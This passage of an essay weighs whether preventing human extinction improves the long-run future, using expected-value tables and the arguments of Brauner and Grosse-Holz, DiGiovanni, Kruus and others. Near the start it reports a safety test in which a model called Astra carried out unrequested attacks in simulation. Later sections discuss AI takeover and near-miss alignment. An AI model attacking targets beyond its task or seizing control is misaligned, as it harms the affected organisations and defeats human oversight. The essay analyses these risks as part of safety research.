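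Much AI safety research tries to establish when AI is becoming too capable for existing safeguards, and it loses much of its value if a company will press ahead whatever the results. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point against people who want to win the race and rely on safety research to make it safe.

For example, suppose a test has a 10% chance of finding a serious problem, fixing the problem would prevent 100 units of harm, and the test itself does 2 units of harm on average. If the company always acts on what it finds, the test prevents a net 8 units of harm on average. If it acts only a fifth of the time, the benefit and harm cancel out, and if it acts less often, the test does more harm than good. The pauses in 2026 suggest that companies do sometimes act, at least when an incident is serious and public.

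Much of the damage also seems avoidable. The UK institute tested Astra in a complete simulation, with no real targets, and found that it would carry out unrequested attacks. A company that tests its models this way can get much of the same information at less risk, although a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

The overall effect of the tests and the pauses is harder to judge. Without the tests, the same models might have attacked real organisations after release, when more people would have been using them and fewer people watching. But they might also never have attacked anyone if nobody had asked them to practise hacking. We also don't know whether a few weeks' delay made later models safer, because nobody can compare them with the models the companies would otherwise have built.

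## Whether preventing extinction makes the future better

Suppose a pandemic warning system saves humanity from extinction. It would still do more harm than good if the future were worse than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill assume that future lives will be good on average. If those lives are bad on average instead, preventing extinction would do enormous harm, because there would be so many of them.

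The expected value of survival is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, minus its expected value if humanity goes extinct. We can assume for now that extinction would leave the universe empty, so there is nothing to subtract.

Suppose survival brings an 80% chance of a future worth +1 and a 20% chance of one worth −3. The expected value of survival is then 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2. If the chances are 75% and 25%, the expected value is zero, so preventing extinction has no expected long-run value. The table varies both the chance of the good future and the value of the bad one.

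| Chance of the good future (+1) | Bad future worth −1 | Bad future worth −3 | Bad future worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| 75% | +0.5 | 0 | −1.75 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.4 |

Someone who is 90% confident that the future will be good should still assign survival a negative expected value if the bad future would be ten times as bad as the good one would be good.

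### Why the future might be good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), make a detailed case for optimism. They focus on futures in which our descendants settle space, because these would contain most of the beings who might ever live.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first ask what would happen if today's world simply spread to other planets. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But most farmed animals live on factory farms, where they probably experience more suffering than pleasure, and many small wild animals die painfully soon after birth. Whether total welfare is positive therefore depends on how much each animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz got a positive total when they weighted animals by their number of neurons, and a negative one when they used the square root of that number. A creature with a millionth of our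 neurons counts as a millionth of a person on the first method and a thousandth on the second, so insects affect the total far more on the second.

Their main argument is about what our descendants, who might include digital minds, will want:

1. They will have much more powerful tools for getting what they want.
2. Some of what they want will concern the welfare of others.
3. If they think carefully about ethics, their values will probably come to resemble the ones we would hold after similar reflection. If they don't, their values will probably be unrelated to ours, because there are far more ways to differ from us than to want the exact opposite.
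4. They will therefore devote many more resources to things we would value than to things we would hate.

An AI that wants only paperclips, for example, has nothing against happy people, just as we have nothing against paperclips.

Our descendants could still do great harm as a side effect of pursuing other goals. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, not to make chickens suffer, and future agents might create vast numbers of sentient digital workers without caring how they feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the good people do deliberately could plausibly outweigh such harm. With the same resources, a mind designed to be happy might experience far more happiness than a mind designed to work would experience suffering.

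Those side effects can determine whether the expected value of the future is positive or negative. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that our descendants share our values and create a future worth +100, a 1% chance that they want suffering and create one worth −100, and a 79% chance that they are indifferent. If indifference leads to a future worth −10, the expected value is 20 − 1 − 7.9 = +11.1. If it leads to one worth −25, the expected value is 20 − 1 − 19.75 = −0.75, even though the chance that our descendants want suffering is still 1%.

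Another reason for optimism is that our descendants could correct our mistakes. If they discover that settling space would be bad, they can decide against it, whereas extinction would remove the choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth fairly little, because people wise and unselfish enough to stop would probably have settled space decently anyway.

| Who controls the future, and which ethical view is right | Value without the option to stop | Value with it |
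|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agents; preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −100 |
| Indifferent agents; happiness matters too | −5 | −5 |
| Good agents; preventing suffering matters most | −10 | 0 |
| Good agents; happiness matters too | +100 | +100 |
| Average | −3.75 | −1.25 |

The option helps only in the third case, and the first case keeps the average negative. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that we should put some effort into improving the future in case humanity survives, not that we should consider making extinction more likely.

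Work on extinction risk may also do good by preventing smaller catastrophes. Pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might end up with worse values or develop dangerous technology less carefully. On Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough estimate, preventing such catastrophes adds about half as much long-run value as preventing extinction does. Peter Wildeford says in *Discussion Thread* (2025), an exchange on the EA Forum, that much work on global catastrophes deals with threats short of extinction. These benefits depend on whether a world recovering from disaster would take a worse path than ours.

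### Why it might be bad

Pessimists worry that if our descendants fill billions of planets or run vast numbers of digital minds, even a small proportion of miserable lives could add up to more suffering than the Earth has ever contained.

Tomasik, quoted by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, says that humane values have only mild control over the world today, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. Governments and companies already produce results that few of their members want.

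DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in 2021, four years before his argument for suspending judgement. He accepts that factory farming will probably end or improve, but doubts that it is a unique mistake. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would soon reduce the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming then expanded enormously. Digital minds may seem even stranger to us than chickens do, so they may be easier to neglect.

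He also considers wild animals. Humanity might one day relieve their suffering, but it might also spread wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people would create wildlife on a million Earth-sized planets adds, in expectation, one Earth's worth of wildlife. On a view that gives priority to preventing suffering, this could cancel the benefit of helping the animals already on Earth.

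His other main argument is that happiness may not be enough to make a future good. Many longtermists think a very good future also needs things such as freedom, knowledge, variety and real relationships. If so, most futures will lack something essential. A world of simple pleasure may then be only slightly good, while a world of simple agony is terrible because pain is bad on its own.

This argument weakens the claim that descendants who want good things will create far more value than indifferent ones destroy. In the last invented example, reducing the value of the best futures from +100 to +40 lowers the expected value of survival from +11.1 to −0.9. But an optimist can reply that people with advanced technology and plenty of time could meet complicated goals, as people already do when they build cities.

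DiGiovanni firmly rejects trying to cause extinction. He argues that altruists should cooperate with people who hold other values, and that an attempt could cause lesser catastrophes and would discredit efforts to reduce suffering. He recommends working to prevent the worst futures instead.

### How much suffering counts

People who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether it would be good. Suppose the good future in the first illustration contains 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 units of suffering, and the bad one contains 1 unit of happiness and 4 of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, these futures are worth +1 and −3. The next table keeps the 80% and 20% chances and changes only the weight of suffering relative to happiness.

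| Weight of suffering | Good future | Bad future | Expected value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.9 | −7 | −0.68 |
| 10 | +0.1 | −39 | −7.72 |

Survival becomes bad in expectation once suffering counts about 23% more than happiness. If the two count equally, it becomes bad in expectation once the chance of the good future falls below 75%.

DiGiovanni defends giving suffering extra weight on the grounds that simply adding up happiness and subtracting suffering leads to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that a world full of very happy people would be worse than one in which a huge population suffers terribly, provided the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living.

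Doubling or tripling the weight of suffering doesn't avoid this repugnant consequence, because doubling or tripling the number of barely good lives would offset the change. DiGiovanni suggests avoiding it entirely by holding that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently extreme suffering. On that view, any very large future is almost certain to be bad on balance, since somebody in it will suffer horribly, and better forecasts could hardly change that conclusion. But the view also has the repugnant implication that an empty universe is better than one with trillions of happy lives and one life of torture.

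Forecasts matter much more to people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally. They need to know how many digital minds will exist, how those minds will feel by default, and whether anyone powerful will care about them, but nobody knows much about any of these things.

Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the balance of happiness and suffering. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses theorists who think humanity's existence has a value of its own. Other people care mainly about those already alive, and *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would kill all of them. Both are good reasons to prevent extinction, but neither shows that the long-run future would be happy.

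### If we know nothing about the future's value

In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) asks what follows if we don't know whether the long-run future is good on balance. In the strong form of this ignorance, we have no information about the value of the future thousands or millions of years from now. In the weak form, we have some information, but our uncertainty is large enough to affect decisions.

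Kruus supports the strong form with evidence that forecasts in economics, politics and other fields become unreliable within decades. He also uses Karl Popper's argument that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, because to predict future knowledge we would need to have it already. He thinks that if we know nothing about the far future, then for every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia, and the two cancel out. The expected value of the long-run future would then be zero, and the value of preventing extinction would come only from saving the people who would die in the catastrophe.

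He applies this to the $250 billion health programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assessed. The cost per year of life saved is

**C / (N × L × R)**

where C is the programme's cost, N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes per century, L is the number of years of life lost in each, and R is the proportion of the risk that the programme removes, here 1%. The original estimates set L at 10¹⁶. Kruus replaces this with 4 × 10¹¹, or 50 years for each of the eight billion people alive today. He compares the results with GiveWell's top charities, which he says save a year of life for about $100.

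Only one of his six cost estimates for the health programme is then below $100, compared with five on the original figures. But Kruus seems to have made an arithmetical error. L falls by a factor of 25,000, so the cost should rise by the same factor, whereas in his results it rises by a factor of only about 250. His results are consistent with an R of 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, instead of 0.01, the share that the programme removes.

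| Expected catastrophes per century | Cost per year of life in Kruus's results | Cost with R = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $32 to $126 | $3,100 to $12,500 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $4,500 to $12,600 | $450,000 to $1.25 million |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $7,900 to $395,000 | $780,000 to $39 million |

The correction strengthens his conclusion about strong ignorance, because the health programme now beats the charities on none of the six estimates. But it undermines his more optimistic finding about the weak form. There he considers futures in which anywhere from 0% to 100% of years of life are good, and gradually moves probability from the worse half to the better half. He reports that a 50.1% chance of a mostly good future is enough for the programme to beat the charities on four of the six estimates. With R corrected, the chance must be about 81%.

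A larger future would make this requirement easier to meet. If the future held 10¹⁸ years of life instead of 10¹⁶, about 50.3% would be enough. Kruus finds the same pattern in how confident we must be of a good future for its expected value to reach 10¹⁴ lives. We would need 50.01% confidence with a population of 10¹⁸, but with only 10¹⁴ people we would have to be certain that everyone's life will be good.

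The strong form is hard to accept as Kruus states it, because we can have evidence about the value of events we can't predict. We can't predict what people will invent in a thousand years, but we have some reason to think they will prefer pleasure to pain, and some reason to think they will neglect beings unlike themselves. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so the argument that justified equal credences in the case of the old lady crossing the road doesn't apply.

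It may be more reasonable to let the chance of a mostly good future range from, say, 45% to 55%. In Kruus's model with 10¹⁶ years of life, the expected value of survival then runs from a loss of 500 trillion years to a gain of 500 trillion. Saving everyone alive today adds 0.4 trillion years, which is too little to settle whether survival is good.

### If other life would take our place

If humans went extinct, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, as Tarsney's model allows. The value of preventing extinction is then the value of the human future minus the expected value of its replacement, which is the replacement's value multiplied by the chance that one appears. This table uses invented figures and a 50% chance of replacement.

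| Value of the human future | Value of the replacement | Value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.15 |
| +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.45 |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.05 |

In the last row, the human future is bad, but preventing extinction is still worthwhile because something worse would otherwise take its place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think other civilisations would probably share fewer of our values, so pessimists about humanity should become considerably less opposed to humanity's survival. Optimists should become somewhat less enthusiastic about it, because other civilisations might have created some of the value they hoped to save.

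DiGiovanni replies that the replacement would have to be much worse than the human future to change a pessimist's mind. If its chance of appearing is one in ten, it must be more than ten times as bad. It would also start later, perhaps by millions or billions of years, so it would reach less of space. We have only one technological species to study, and its record includes both widening sympathy and factory farms, so any estimate of how aliens would compare with us is a guess.

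Our descendants might also find suffering elsewhere and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this could make survival worthwhile even for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Their rough estimate assumes that future agents will put 40 times as much effort into goals we would share as into opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks a ratio of 10 is the most we can justify, and finds that using 10 instead of 40 reverses the result.

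### Why an AI takeover is different

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the planets empty for a long time, perhaps forever, but an AI that took over would probably settle them itself. Preventing an AI takeover therefore changes who controls a large future, and it does good if humans would run that future better than the AI.

Greaves and MacAskill noted that the case for AI safety work depends less on optimism about humanity. If a future under human control is worth −0.2 and one under AI control is worth −1, preventing an AI takeover is worth +0.8. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that, on nearly all moral views, a future guided by human values would be better than one guided by an AI with arbitrary goals.

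DiGiovanni is less sure. He tentatively thinks such an AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would, since it would have less interest in filling space with living beings, though either might create sentient digital workers.

Tomasik has raised a more specific worry about AI that is nearly but not quite aligned with human values. An AI whose goals don't involve people might create few minds like ours, but one whose goals include keeping people alive, based on a mistaken idea of what makes life worth living, could keep enormous numbers of them alive in misery. Bringing an AI's goals closer to human values might therefore make the outcome worse until the last important mistakes are corrected.

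Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI in 2019, when a programming error reversed the scores used to train a language model. The model learned to write fluent text of the kind that human raters had been told to mark lowest. The information it had learned about what people wanted could also be used to do the opposite.

Suppose, using invented figures, that success at alignment is worth +1, complete failure 0, and a near miss −10.

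| | Complete failure | Near miss | Success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without more safety work | 50% | 5% | 45% | −0.05 |
| With more safety work | 30% | 8% | 62% | −0.18 |

The work makes success much more likely but lowers the expected value, because each extra percentage point of near misses cancels ten points of success. If near misses rose by only one point and success by 19, the work would raise the expected value. Safety researchers can also try to prevent near misses directly, for example by ensuring that people can still correct an AI after they start using it. The OpenAI researchers found their error when the training run ended and could then fix it. Tomasik's concern is a good reason to consider which kind of failure a programme prevents, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how common near misses would be.

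### Improving the future if humanity survives

A donor who doubts that survival is good could try to improve the future that survival would bring. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this work deserves much more attention. They calculate the future's expected value by multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive, measured as a share of the best we could achieve. They also think a future could seem pleasant and still fall far short of the best, because a single moral mistake could waste most of its value.

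Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, its future will be worth 10% of the best possible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future ideal if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Nobody can make the future ideal, but improving it from 10% of the best possible to 12.5% would do as much good as ending the risk of extinction.

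That comparison doesn't show which is the better use of money. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is generally easier to prevent a particular event this century than to influence values millions of years from now. Tarsney also expects changes in moral values to be easier to reverse.

Work on the quality of the future can do good even if survival is bad, for example by changing a future worth −3 into one worth −1. But a donor still has to know which changes are improvements, and people who disagree about the value of survival often disagree about that too.

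A campaign to make people care more about animals might attract some supporters who want to relieve the suffering of wild animals and others who want to protect wild ecosystems and eventually establish them on other planets. Someone who wants to reduce suffering might count mainly helping the first group as a gain of 1 and mainly helping the second as a loss of 2, while a conservationist would reverse the signs. On the first view, the campaign's expected value is +0.1 if it has a 70% chance of mainly helping the first group and a 30% chance of mainly helping the second, but −0.05 if the chances are 65% and 35%.

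A donor could instead try to keep any one group from imposing its values permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour such work, including efforts to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. This seems safer than promoting a particular set of values, because people with different ideas of a good future can mostly agree that a dictator is unlikely to choose it. But it still depends on many people arguing, bargaining and changing their minds doing better than whoever would otherwise have taken control. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most might fear that a free and divided civilisation would always contain people willing to cause it.
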